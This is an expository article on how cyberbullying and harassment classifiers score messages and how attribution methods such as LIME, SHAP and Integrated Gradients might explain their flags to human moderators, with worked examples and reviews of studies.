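# Explaining the Decisions of Cyberbullying Classifiers to Moderators

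## How harassment classifiers work and why they are hard to explain

Cyberbullying is repeated, deliberate online aggression against someone in a weaker position. Large platforms carry far more messages than people can read, so they use software to pick out the ones that may be abusive. A harassment classifier is a model that scores or labels messages as bullying, harassment, hate speech or similar abuse. If the score is high enough, the system flags the message as possibly breaking a rule, and a moderator decides what to do with it. The moderator may be a paid reviewer, a volunteer who helps run an online community, or a member of school staff. Often the moderator sees the message and the flag but no explanation of how the message led to the flag.

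The decisions of harassment classifiers are hard to explain for two reasons. Modern classifiers compute their scores from millions or billions of numbers that no person set by hand. Researchers also do not agree on what cyberbullying is, so it is unclear what a good explanation of a "bullying" flag would have to show.

### What counts as cyberbullying

The definition of bullying comes from research on schoolchildren. *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text* lists the psychologist Dan Olweus's three criteria: an intention to harm, repetition over time, and an imbalance of power between bully and victim. A popular definition of cyberbullying keeps all three and adds electronic contact, but many others drop repetition or the imbalance of power.

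Smith, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A thematic analysis of adolescents' perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression* that the criteria of repetition, intent and power are each hard to apply online. One cruel post can count as repetition if people keep sharing it. Intent is hard to judge without a face or a tone of voice, so an observer has to infer it from persistence or ask how a reasonable person would take the message. Power can come from technical skill, anonymity, or the victim's inability to stop a post from spreading.

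Researchers apply the definition loosely. Smith and colleagues cite a review of research on adolescents in which only 2 of 25 definitions contained every criterion. *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020) found no agreed definition in machine learning. Every definition it found used some but not all of five criteria: aggression, repetition, harmful intent, visibility among peers, and power imbalance. It also found that some researchers never published the criteria they gave to the people labelling their data.

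People also confuse cyberbullying with related kinds of language, which *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates as follows. Hate speech attacks a group for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Toxic language is rude or disrespectful enough to disrupt a conversation or drive people out of it. Offensive language may insult or hurt, and includes profanity. A reader can in principle recognise any of these in a single post. Cyberbullying usually has one victim and goes on over time, so a single message may contain almost none of the evidence. For example, "See you at lunch :)" is friendly from a friend but a threat from someone who has hit the recipient twice this week.

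Many computational studies label single posts anyway. Huang and colleagues describe this mismatch as consequential, and *SCCD* (2025), which introduces a Chinese dataset of sessions, also finds that existing work concentrates on isolated posts and comments. A session is a post with its comments, or a run of messages between the same people, judged as a whole. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) similarly reports that early systems classified messages one at a time from their words and syntax, and often missed the context. So much of what is called cyberbullying detection is detection of offensive posts.

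Few studies test explanations on cyberbullying itself, so research on hate speech and toxicity is important to the subject. Hate speech researchers have tested more explanations, on the same kinds of classifier and the same kind of input, one post at a time. Their findings about how a classifier arrives at a score should transfer fairly well to cyberbullying, but their findings about whether an explanation helps a person judge a post transfer less well, because judging a hateful post seldom requires assessing repetition or power.

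### From message to decision

A pupil might write to another in a group chat, "nobody wants you there, stay home lol". Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, divide the handling of such messages into four stages: producing labels and features to train on, detection, human review with appeals, and auditing. During detection, a model turns the text into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system compares the score with a threshold that someone at the platform chose. If the score is above the threshold, the system either removes the message immediately or sends it to a queue for human review, where a moderator decides what to do with it.

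Classifiers differ mainly in how they get from the text to the score. In the oldest design, developers choose features by hand: the number of words on a list of insults, second-person pronouns, capital letters, phrases that exclude someone. The computer then learns a weight for each feature from labelled examples. A common version, logistic regression, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

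$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of a feature, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a baseline. Suppose the baseline is −2.0. The message has one "you" (weight 0.5), two exclusion phrases (0.9 each), no listed insults (2.5 each) and one "lol" (−0.4). The total is −0.1 and the score 0.48, just under a threshold of 0.5, so no flag. Without the "lol" the total would be 0.3 and the score 0.57, and the message would go to the queue. Anyone with the weights can work this out on paper. Each product $w_i x_i$ is an attribution, a number for a word or other input that expresses how much it raised or lowered the classifier's score. In this design the attributions are exact, at least for the total $z$.

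A fine-tuned neural network learns its features during training. The standard example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has about 110 million adjustable numbers. BERT splits the message into tokens (words and pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. It then passes the lists through twelve layers, each of which updates every token's list with information from all the others. By the last layer, the numbers for "home" depend on everything else in the message, including "nobody" and "lol". A small output layer turns the result into a score. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words, and developers then fine-tune it by adjusting its numbers further on labelled messages until its scores match the labels. Kath and colleagues note that this takes thousands of hand-labelled examples, and that such classifiers may catch a plain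 insult but miss sarcasm or coded language.

The newest design uses a large language model prompted with the text of a policy rule, the message, and an instruction to judge whether the message breaks the rule. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and generates its answer one token at a time. Developers can use the probability of "yes" as a score, ask the model to write a rating, or use the verdict without a score. This design needs no labelled examples from the platform, and developers can change the policy by editing the prompt. The model can also generate a reason on request. Kath and colleagues write that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so a faster model handles most of the traffic and the language model handles the hard cases. Two models can therefore contribute to a single flag, and a reason written by the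 language model doesn't explain why the faster model passed the message on.

In 2024, for example, Reddit introduced a harassment filter that moderators can switch on. These moderators are unpaid volunteers on user-run forums called subreddits. According to company text quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit will now use an AI model to fight harassment (APK teardown)*, the filter is a large language model that Reddit trained on moderators' actions and on content that its own tools and enforcement teams had removed. By that description, it learned from examples, as a fine-tuned BERT does. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*, citing Reddit's help page, reports that moderators choose a low or a high setting and can list keywords for the filter to let through. The low setting "filters the least content but with the most accurate results". Posts and comments caught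 by the filter appear in the review queue with the tag "potential harassment", as CCStartup (2024) also reports. The tag gives moderators a category but not which words mattered, how close the score was to the threshold, or which rule the post may have broken.

The queue around that tag supplies some context, but apparently too little. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about how they use the queue. Reddit's newer interface can open one panel with the surrounding discussion and another with the user's history in that subreddit. More than 84% of the moderators still left the queue at least sometimes to find more context, mostly to read the rest of the conversation or check whether the author had a record of trolling. The survey covered all kinds of rule-breaking, not just harassment, but any sign of repetition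 or power imbalance would appear in the user's past behaviour and the course of the conversation.

Reddit's newer system is closer to the policy-prompted design. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether a match goes to the queue, into a filter or straight to removal. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and has said it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and other new tools are eventually meant to take over enforcement from AutoModerator, Reddit's older pattern-matching tool. AutoModerator is crude, but a moderator can look up the pattern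 that caught a comment. Replacing it with a language model adds sensitivity to context but removes that easy check.

### Why moderators need more than a flag

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 of 1,000,000 messages (1%) are bullying. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Bullying | Not bullying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
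| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags, or about 31%, are right. The classifier makes this many mistakes despite sounding good because harmless messages outnumber bullying by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false flags. A moderator who accepted every flag would punish people for 19,800 harmless messages.

With a higher threshold, a larger share of flags are right, but the classifier misses more bullying. If the higher threshold cuts wrong flags to 0.5% of harmless messages but catches only 70% of the bullying, 7,000 flags are right and 4,950 are wrong, so about 59% are right. The number of missed cases rises from 1,000 to 3,000. The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how common bullying is. With the original error rates, about 83% of flags would be right on a forum where 10% of messages are bullying.

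Real classifiers have done worse than the invented one. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested a language model on 744 Reddit posts against the rules of their subreddits, which cover much more than harassment. The model correctly passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts and caught 43.1% of the violations. At those rates, if 1% of posts broke the rules, about 5% of its flags would be correct. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and the share of rule-breaking posts varies by forum, so this figure can't be used to estimate how current systems perform. It does show how strongly the share of correct flags depends on the error rate for acceptable posts.

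Moderators have little time to tell correct flags from incorrect ones. One volunteer in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey described clearing a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or roughly four seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the 28,800 flags would take 32 hours.

An explanation helps a moderator sort flags only if it tends to look different on the 19,800 wrong flags than on the 9,000 right ones. If every flag comes with an equally persuasive explanation, the moderator has more to read but still can't tell which flags are wrong.

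### Where the opacity comes from

Harassment classifiers are hard to explain partly because they compute so many unlabeled values. For a ten-token message, the smaller BERT model produces 768 numbers per token in each of twelve layers, or more than 92,000 intermediate values, none of them labeled "exclusion" or "threat". Whatever the network has learned about exclusion may be spread over many values, each of which may also help represent other things. Large language models produce far more values. A complete record of the computation would be accurate, but a moderator could not use it in four seconds.

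Classifiers also respond to combinations of words, which makes it hard to say how much each word contributed to a score. Suppose a message scores 0.1 if it contains neither "nobody wants you there" nor "stay home", 0.1 if it contains only one of them, and 0.8 if it contains both. The first phrase alone could be harmless, as in "nobody wants you there before nine". Deleting either phrase from the message with both lowers the score by 0.7, but crediting each phrase with 0.7 gives a total of 1.4, twice the actual rise. Splitting the rise evenly gives each phrase 0.35. Adding the phrases one at a time gives the first no credit and the second all 0.7. All three calculations describe the classifier correctly, but a moderator who sees words coloured by their credit would get a different picture from each.

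A trained classifier's score is a guess at what label people would have given, and people disagree. In *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015), several labellers voted on whether each session was cyberaggression and, separately, whether it was cyberbullying, after reading definitions and examples of both. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022) warns that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, may go by offensive words instead of the definition. Kath and colleagues collect similar evidence on abusive language generally. In one study, annotators agreed only moderately on implicitly toxic statements, and in another, the people most inclined to put themselves down marked more messages as harmful.

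If half the labellers would call the pupil's message bullying and half would call it teasing, a score of 0.5 reflects that disagreement, but highlighting words in the message won't show it. Flags from Reddit's harassment filter can also be hard to explain. The filter is trained partly on past moderation decisions, so it may ultimately flag a post because moderators in other subreddits, with other rules, removed similar posts.

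Classifiers also change. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* notes that slang, emojis and veiled insults shift quickly. Models with fixed training data fall behind, so platforms have to update them. An update can change which words affect the classifier's decisions without moderators being told. A volunteer who learned in spring that the filter flags too much sports banter may be discounting correct flags by autumn. Explanation methods tested on the old version need to be tested again on the new one.

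With a policy-prompted model, the wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. A platform might change "messages that demean a person" to "messages meant to demean a person" for legal reasons and find that the model classifies borderline cases differently. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2024, in which Yao gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, descriptions of the reader's psychological traits along with each message. When the traits clashed strongly with the message, up to 9% of classifications changed. They also say that some language models consistently under-report abuse and others over-report it, whatever the prompt. A verdict therefore depends partly on the policy and partly on how a company trained the model, and the moderator usually sees neither.

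Finally, platforms keep some information about their filters' decisions secret. lyra (2026), in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, recalls moderating a few small subreddits and seeing only the word "Auto" when a site-wide filter removed something. About five years ago, a fault briefly exposed the internal notes behind such removals. One note listed a spam score of 0.7294469, an account age of 0.06 days, a karma (vote) total of −1 and four user reports. These notes concerned spam, and Reddit's harassment filter may work differently, but they show that a platform can record useful reasons for a removal and withhold them from moderators. Platforms have legitimate motives for secrecy, since someone who knows the threshold can write messages that stay just below it, and the exposed note also contained the user's email domain, internet provider and browser details, which volunteer moderators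 should not see. Still, moderators want more detail, and one of Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's respondents complained that several distinct report options all appear in the queue as "spam".

### What an explanation can be

Suppose the system attaches this explanation to a flag: "This message excludes the recipient from an event." Most moderators would find it convincing. Researchers call this quality plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's output. The classifier may have scored the message highly because "nobody" and "you" often occurred together in abusive training posts, in which case the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The same problem arises if another message scored highly because of a dialect word that labellers had wrongly treated as hostile, and the explanation gives a different, convincing reason. An explanation can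 also be faithful but implausible. For example, an accurate report that "lol" lowered the score by a certain amount may seem like nonsense to a moderator.

An explanation that is plausible but not faithful to how the classifier produced its score is dangerous because it makes wrong flags look as well founded as right ones. This encourages overreliance, where moderators accept the classifier's output even when it is wrong. A faithful explanation of a mistaken score helps only if the moderator can recognise the mistake in it.

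Explanations also differ in scope. An explanation of one decision tells a moderator why the classifier flagged a particular message. An explanation of the whole model tells a policy manager or auditor what the classifier treats as harassment and which kinds of message it gets wrong. For logistic regression, one table of weights provides both explanations. For a neural network, the two are separate, and explanations of a hundred individual flags may not reliably explain the next hundred.

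Reports on Rules Hub don't make clear whether it explains individual decisions. Android Authority says that moderators can inspect logs to see why the system took an action, which would be an explanation of one decision. Reddit's statement, as quoted by Social Media Today, offers logs and insights "to understand how community rules are performing", which could be no more than statistics about a rule. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit now also suggests removal reasons to moderators, based on the subreddit's existing list and the content being removed. These suggestions help a moderator justify a removal but don't explain why a classifier flagged the post.

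Proposals for what moderators should get instead fall into five broad groups. The first is to highlight the words that raised the score, with an attribution for each. The second is to identify features and concepts inside the network, such as threat or sarcasm, and report which of them contributed to the flag. The third is to train the classifier to give reasons, either as a rationale, which is a span of text marked as the reason for the label, or as a structured explanation, which tags spans to show how parts of the post match a rule, such as the target and the type of abuse. The fourth is to have a language model write a free-text explanation of the verdict. The fifth, favoured by sceptics of the other four, is to put the effort into limits on what classifiers may do alone, independent audits, and appeals that can reverse a bad decision.

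## The case for highlighting the words that raised the score

Suppose a classifier flags "proud to be gay and going to prom" as harassment, and the review queue shows "gay" in bright red and the other words in grey. A moderator can quickly see that the score rests on the wrong word. Word highlighting is meant to help moderators catch such errors using their own knowledge of language. The platform doesn't have to change its classifier. It runs a second program that calculates an attribution for each word, which is an estimate of how much that word raised or lowered the score.

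*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that people can accept or reject a classifier's prediction once they see what it rests on, because they usually know something about the subject. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of its test posts right. Highlighting showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this because the test posts contained the same irrelevant words.

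Supporters also don't want to give up accuracy for clarity. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models are often hard for even experts to interpret. In *Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models*, Mosca (2020) looked for tools that explain hate speech classifiers without making them less accurate. He settled on Lundberg and Lee's family of methods and recommended tailoring the explanation to its audience. For a moderator, that would presumably mean a display readable in seconds rather than an engineer's chart.

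Ribeiro and colleagues tested their idea on people, though not on moderators. Crowdworkers compared the newsgroup classifier with a version trained on cleaned-up posts. The original did better on the old test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on fresh web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), and most crowdworkers picked the cleaned-up version after seeing highlights for a handful of posts. In another test, 27 graduate students saw a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. Participants in both tests judged a whole classifier. A moderator has to decide whether one flag is right, usually from a classifier with subtler faults, so explanations need separate experiments on that task.

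### A two-word example

The obvious way to compute an attribution is to delete a word and see how far the score falls. Take the invented message "you whale" and a classifier that gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "you" | 0.10 |
| "whale" | 0.15 |
| "you whale" | 0.75 |

Deleting "you" lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.15, a drop of 0.60. Deleting "whale" lowers it to 0.10, a drop of 0.65. As with "nobody wants you there" and "stay home" earlier, the drops add up to more than the actual rise, here 1.25 compared with 0.70. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the credit among the words more carefully.

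### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is Ribeiro and colleagues' method. It fits a very simple model that imitates the classifier on messages close to the flagged one, and takes the attributions from the simple model:

1. Make several thousand copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, larger the more the copy resembles the original.
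4. Find the additive model that best predicts the recorded scores, using no more than $K$ words.
5. Highlight those words according to their weights in the additive model.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the message, $f$ is the classifier and $z$ is an altered copy of the message. The string of ones and zeros $z'$ records which words remain in the copy. $G$ is the set of additive models, and each $g$ predicts a score as a constant plus one weight per word kept. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. The selected model is $\xi(x)$, and its word weights are the attributions.

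"You whale" has only four possible copies, including the full message and the empty one. If all four have equal weight, the best additive model gives "you" a score of 0.325 and "whale" 0.375. If the full message has weight 1, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, the scores rise to 0.49 and 0.54. An even narrower neighbourhood moves them towards the 0.60 and 0.65 that simple deletion gives. How brightly each word is highlighted therefore depends partly on $\sigma$, a setting that a developer chose and that moderators don't see.

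LIME needs only the classifier's scores, so a platform can use it even on a service rented from another company. But it needs many scores for each explanation. In one timing test, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation, which took under three seconds on a laptop. With 5,000 copies per flag, the 28,800 flags in the earlier example would require 144 million extra runs of the classifier. LIME also generates the copies at random, so two explanations of the same flag may differ. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that an additive model may not be able to describe the classifier faithfully if it responds to combinations of words even among close copies, as it does with "You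 whale".

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the winnings increase when they join. The method then averages each member's credit over every possible joining order.

For "you whale" there are two orders. If "you" comes first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10, and "whale" then adds 0.65. If "whale" comes first, it adds 0.10 and "you" then adds 0.60. The average for "you" is (0.05 + 0.60)/2 = 0.325, and for "whale" (0.65 + 0.10)/2 = 0.375. They sum to 0.70, the whole rise. The general formula is

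$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of word $i$, $N$ the set of all $n$ words in the message, $S$ any group of words without $i$, $|S|$ the number of words in that group, and $v(S)$ the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

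Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), applies Shapley values to classifiers. They proved that among additive explanations, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions plus the starting score equal the actual score; an absent word gets an attribution of zero; and if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, that word's attribution doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. With four equally weighted copies, for instance, LIME's additive model predicts 0.61 for "you whale" instead of the actual score, 0.75.

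Exact Shapley values are expensive, because a 20-word message has over a million possible groups of words. Lundberg and Lee therefore found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of words and $|z'|$ the number that a copy keeps. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete message, which forces the simple model to match both scores exactly. This version, Kernel SHAP, can work from a sample of copies.

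SHAP also requires a way to represent a missing word. In principle, it averages the classifier's score over the words that could have filled the gap, given the words that remain. In practice, developers use cruder substitutes, and the resulting fragments may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid deleting words. Instead, a program gradually fades in the numbers that represent the words, from all zeros to their real values. At each step the gradient measures how much the score would change if one number rose slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects along the way:

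$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the classifier's score, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input number of the message, and $x'_i$ is the corresponding number in the baseline, or starting point. $\alpha$ runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full message). The fraction after the integral sign is the gradient. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers that represent it.

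To try this on "you whale", let $a$ and $b$ be how far "you" and "whale" have faded in, and suppose the score is $0.05+0.05a+0.10b+0.55ab$, which matches all four scores in the table. Both words fade in together, so $a=b=\alpha$. The gradient for "you" is $0.05+0.55\alpha$, which averages 0.325 over the path, and the gradient for "whale" is $0.10+0.55\alpha$, which averages 0.375. These averages happen to equal the Shapley values, but the two methods disagree for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley's method splits it evenly. They call preferring either method "somewhat subjective".

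The attributions always sum to the difference between the message's score and the baseline's, so developers can use this to check the calculation. It usually takes 20 to 300 steps, which is far less computation than LIME needs, but it requires access to the inside of the network. The all-zero baseline is also not a message anyone could send. The mathematical case is less settled than it first looked. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain principles. The paper offers four replacement sets of principles, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

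### What the highlights leave out

In the invented classifier, "you" alone adds 0.05 to the score and "whale" alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.55 of the rise appears only when both words are present. Shapley's method splits this 0.55 equally between them, so the moderator sees both words highlighted with similar brightness.

A different classifier could produce the same display. Suppose it scores a post 0.05 with neither word, 0.375 with only "you", 0.425 with only "whale" and 0.75 with both. Each word now adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, and the Shapley values are again 0.325 and 0.375. Unlike the first classifier, this one would give high scores to harmless posts about marine life, but a moderator couldn't tell the two apart from the highlights.

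The deletion drops are no clearer, because they make each word look responsible for nearly the entire score. A moderator could subtract each drop from 0.75 and find that neither word scores much alone, but this works only because the message has two words, and nobody clearing a queue at four seconds per item will do it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs.

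A supporter could point out that moderators combine the words themselves, since anyone who reads "you whale" recognises the insult. But a moderator who does this has judged the message by reading it, and the highlights have added little. Highlights would be more useful for predicting which other messages the classifier will get wrong, and for that the difference between the two classifiers matters a great deal.

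Showing two numbers for each word, its necessity and its sufficiency, would help. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures how much a hate speech classification depends on a word and, separately, how far that word is enough to produce it. By those measures, "you" and "whale" are both necessary for the high score, but neither is sufficient.

### Highlights in cyberbullying research

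Cyberbullying researchers have widely adopted these methods, mostly by applying them to a new classifier and printing a few examples. *Method for neural network cyberbullying detection in text content with visual analytic*, a December 2024 workshop paper by Krak, Sobko and colleagues, lists six earlier systems for bullying or abusive text that use LIME, SHAP or both.

Krak and colleagues trained BERT on a public Kaggle dataset to recognise bullying about age, ethnicity, gender or religion, plus a category for everything else. They used LIME to explain one message, which told someone that their God had no place here and which BERT scored at 99.86% for religious bullying. The paper shows the result as coloured text, as bar charts for each type of bullying, and as a chart of each word's average importance across types. The first colour scheme showed words that lowered a score as brightly as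 words that raised it, so the researchers added a second with separate shades. Sobko's *Method for Interpreting the Results of Cyberbullying Detection in Textual Content* (2024) reports the same scores and example, so the two publications amount to one piece of evidence.

Before training, Krak and colleagues removed every message labeled "not cyberbullying". Their classifier therefore learned to distinguish between types of bullying, but not to distinguish bullying from harmless messages. The displays may explain why a message counts as religious rather than gender bullying, but they can't show whether highlights reveal when a harmless message has been flagged by mistake. Krak and colleagues conclude that people can understand the decisions from the displays, but they leave experiments with moderators or psychologists to future work.

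*A Hybrid DeBERTa and Gated Broad Learning System for Cyberbullying Detection* (Kumar, 2025) uses more methods on a more accurate kind of classifier. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, turns the text into features. A smaller network then suppresses weak signals and makes the decision. Accuracy ranged from 79.3% on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, to 95.41% on SOSNet, a dataset of tweets. Kumar also averaged the Integrated Gradients attributions of common words and phrases in a third dataset, Mendeley-I, which has about 61,000 records from several platforms. The averages were 0.52 for "stupid", 0.39 for "people like you" and 0.35 for "you".

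The high value for "you" makes some sense because bullying has a target, but most friendly conversation is also addressed to someone. Kumar's list of errors includes a message that began "People like you make me sick" and demanded that someone's behaviour stop. The classifier flagged it, although the dataset labels it harmless because it was a reply to abuse. The paper doesn't give attributions for that message, but if "people like you" were highlighted, a moderator would see a phrase that seems to justify the flag.

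In Kumar's one LIME example, "Islam", "learn" and "racism" are identified as words that raised a message's score. This could be a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut, since people who object to racism also use the word, but the paper presents the example as an illustration of transparency and doesn't investigate further. The calibration check is also weak. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, about 90% of the messages it scores at 0.9 really are bullying. Kumar shows how the confidence scores are distributed and notes that some errors occur at extreme confidence, but doesn't make this comparison. The study also didn't involve any moderators.

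In *AI-Enabled User-Specific Cyberbullying Severity Detection with Explainability*, Prama, Amrin and colleagues (2025) gave their network information about the recipient, such as gender, race, depression and past bullying, along with the comments. Their Facebook data covered 400 adolescents and came from a project called BullyBlocker. They used LIME to explain two comments, and in the bullying one it picked out a sexist insult. SHAP ranked the comment text as the most important input, with race, internet use, disciplinary problems and gender also prominent.

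Prama and colleagues treat the ranking as partly a finding about who gets bullied. But they computed the severity labels with a formula that adds the comment's negativity, its similarity to a list of bullying words, and a vulnerability score built from the recipient's gender, race, history and so on. A network trained on these labels will learn to use those inputs, and SHAP will show that it does, so the ranking describes the labelling formula at least as much as it describes bullying. They also removed common words from the text before training. If they used the standard English list from the toolkit they name, which includes "you", the network would have received "you whale" as "whale". Their stated objectives don't include a test with moderators.

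### Finding shortcuts and correcting them

Attributions have a better record as a tool for developers. Hate speech classifiers often learn to treat words such as "gay", "black" or "Muslim" as signs of hate, because those words are common in the hateful posts they train on. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they frequently relied on such words. The services too often flagged replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate that avoided explicit terms.

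Classifiers make a similar error with African American English. Hartmann and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Sap and colleagues that surface markers of the dialect correlate more strongly with hate speech than those of "White-aligned" English. Highlights are riskier here because a moderator who doesn't know a dialect word may take it for an insult and trust the flag more, whereas one who sees "gay" highlighted in a harmless post will recognise the mistake. Developers also can't list dialect features as easily as group names, because dialect shows in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary.

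Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used attributions to correct the identity-word shortcut, not just to find it. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They drew up a list of 25 group words from the highest weights of a simple logistic regression, then measured how strongly BERT reacted to them with a method called Sampling and Occlusion. This masks a phrase while a language model keeps replacing the neighbouring words, so that the result reflects the phrase itself and not one particular context:

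$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x)-s(x\setminus p)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the phrase, $s(x)$ the classifier's raw score for hate over non-hate, $x\setminus p$ the message with the phrase masked, and $\mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}$ the average over the replacement neighbours $x_\delta$. Group words such as "jews", "muslim" and "mexican" ranked among the 20 most important. Kennedy and colleagues then trained BERT again with a penalty on those attributions:

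$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}[\phi(w)]^2$$

$\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual measure of error that training reduces, $S$ is the list of group words, $w$ is a group word that occurs in the message, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Integrated Gradients). The classifier can still use "Muslim" together with its context, but training penalizes it for reacting to the word alone.

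To test this they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group words and, apart from quotations, no hate speech. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Training method | Articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Gab flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Group words deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
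| Penalty, $\alpha=1.0$ | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

With the strong penalty, the classifier raised less than half as many false flags on news without missing more hate, although a smaller share of its flags on Gab were correct. Deleting the group words reduced false flags about as much but made the classifier miss more hate. After the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. This is good evidence that attributions can improve a classifier, but developers used them, starting from a list of suspect words, and no moderator looked at the highlights.

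Later results are mixed. *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021) repeated the experiment with the original code. On Gab data, the weaker penalty cut false flags on news from 29.5% to 25.4%, a smaller drop from a higher starting rate than in the original experiment. With training posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, false flags rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had found a drop from 7.7% to 4.6%. *ER-Test* (2022) found that on unfamiliar datasets, hate speech models trained with this kind of penalty tended to show more bias on group words than models trained without it.

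In the broadest comparison, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on toxic comments, with BERT-type classifiers and prompted language models. For each comment, they measured how much the model's confidence changed when they swapped one group for another, such as "Muslim" for "Christian", and checked whether the group word's attribution predicted the change. The best methods predicted it fairly reliably. For BERT, the best method was simply deleting the word. Attributions also helped to reduce bias during training, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so a developer can't assume that the classifier with the lowest attributions for group words is the least biased.

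Developers who already have a list of group words can run the swap test directly, without attributions. Highlights are more useful for finding shortcuts that nobody thought to list, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data.

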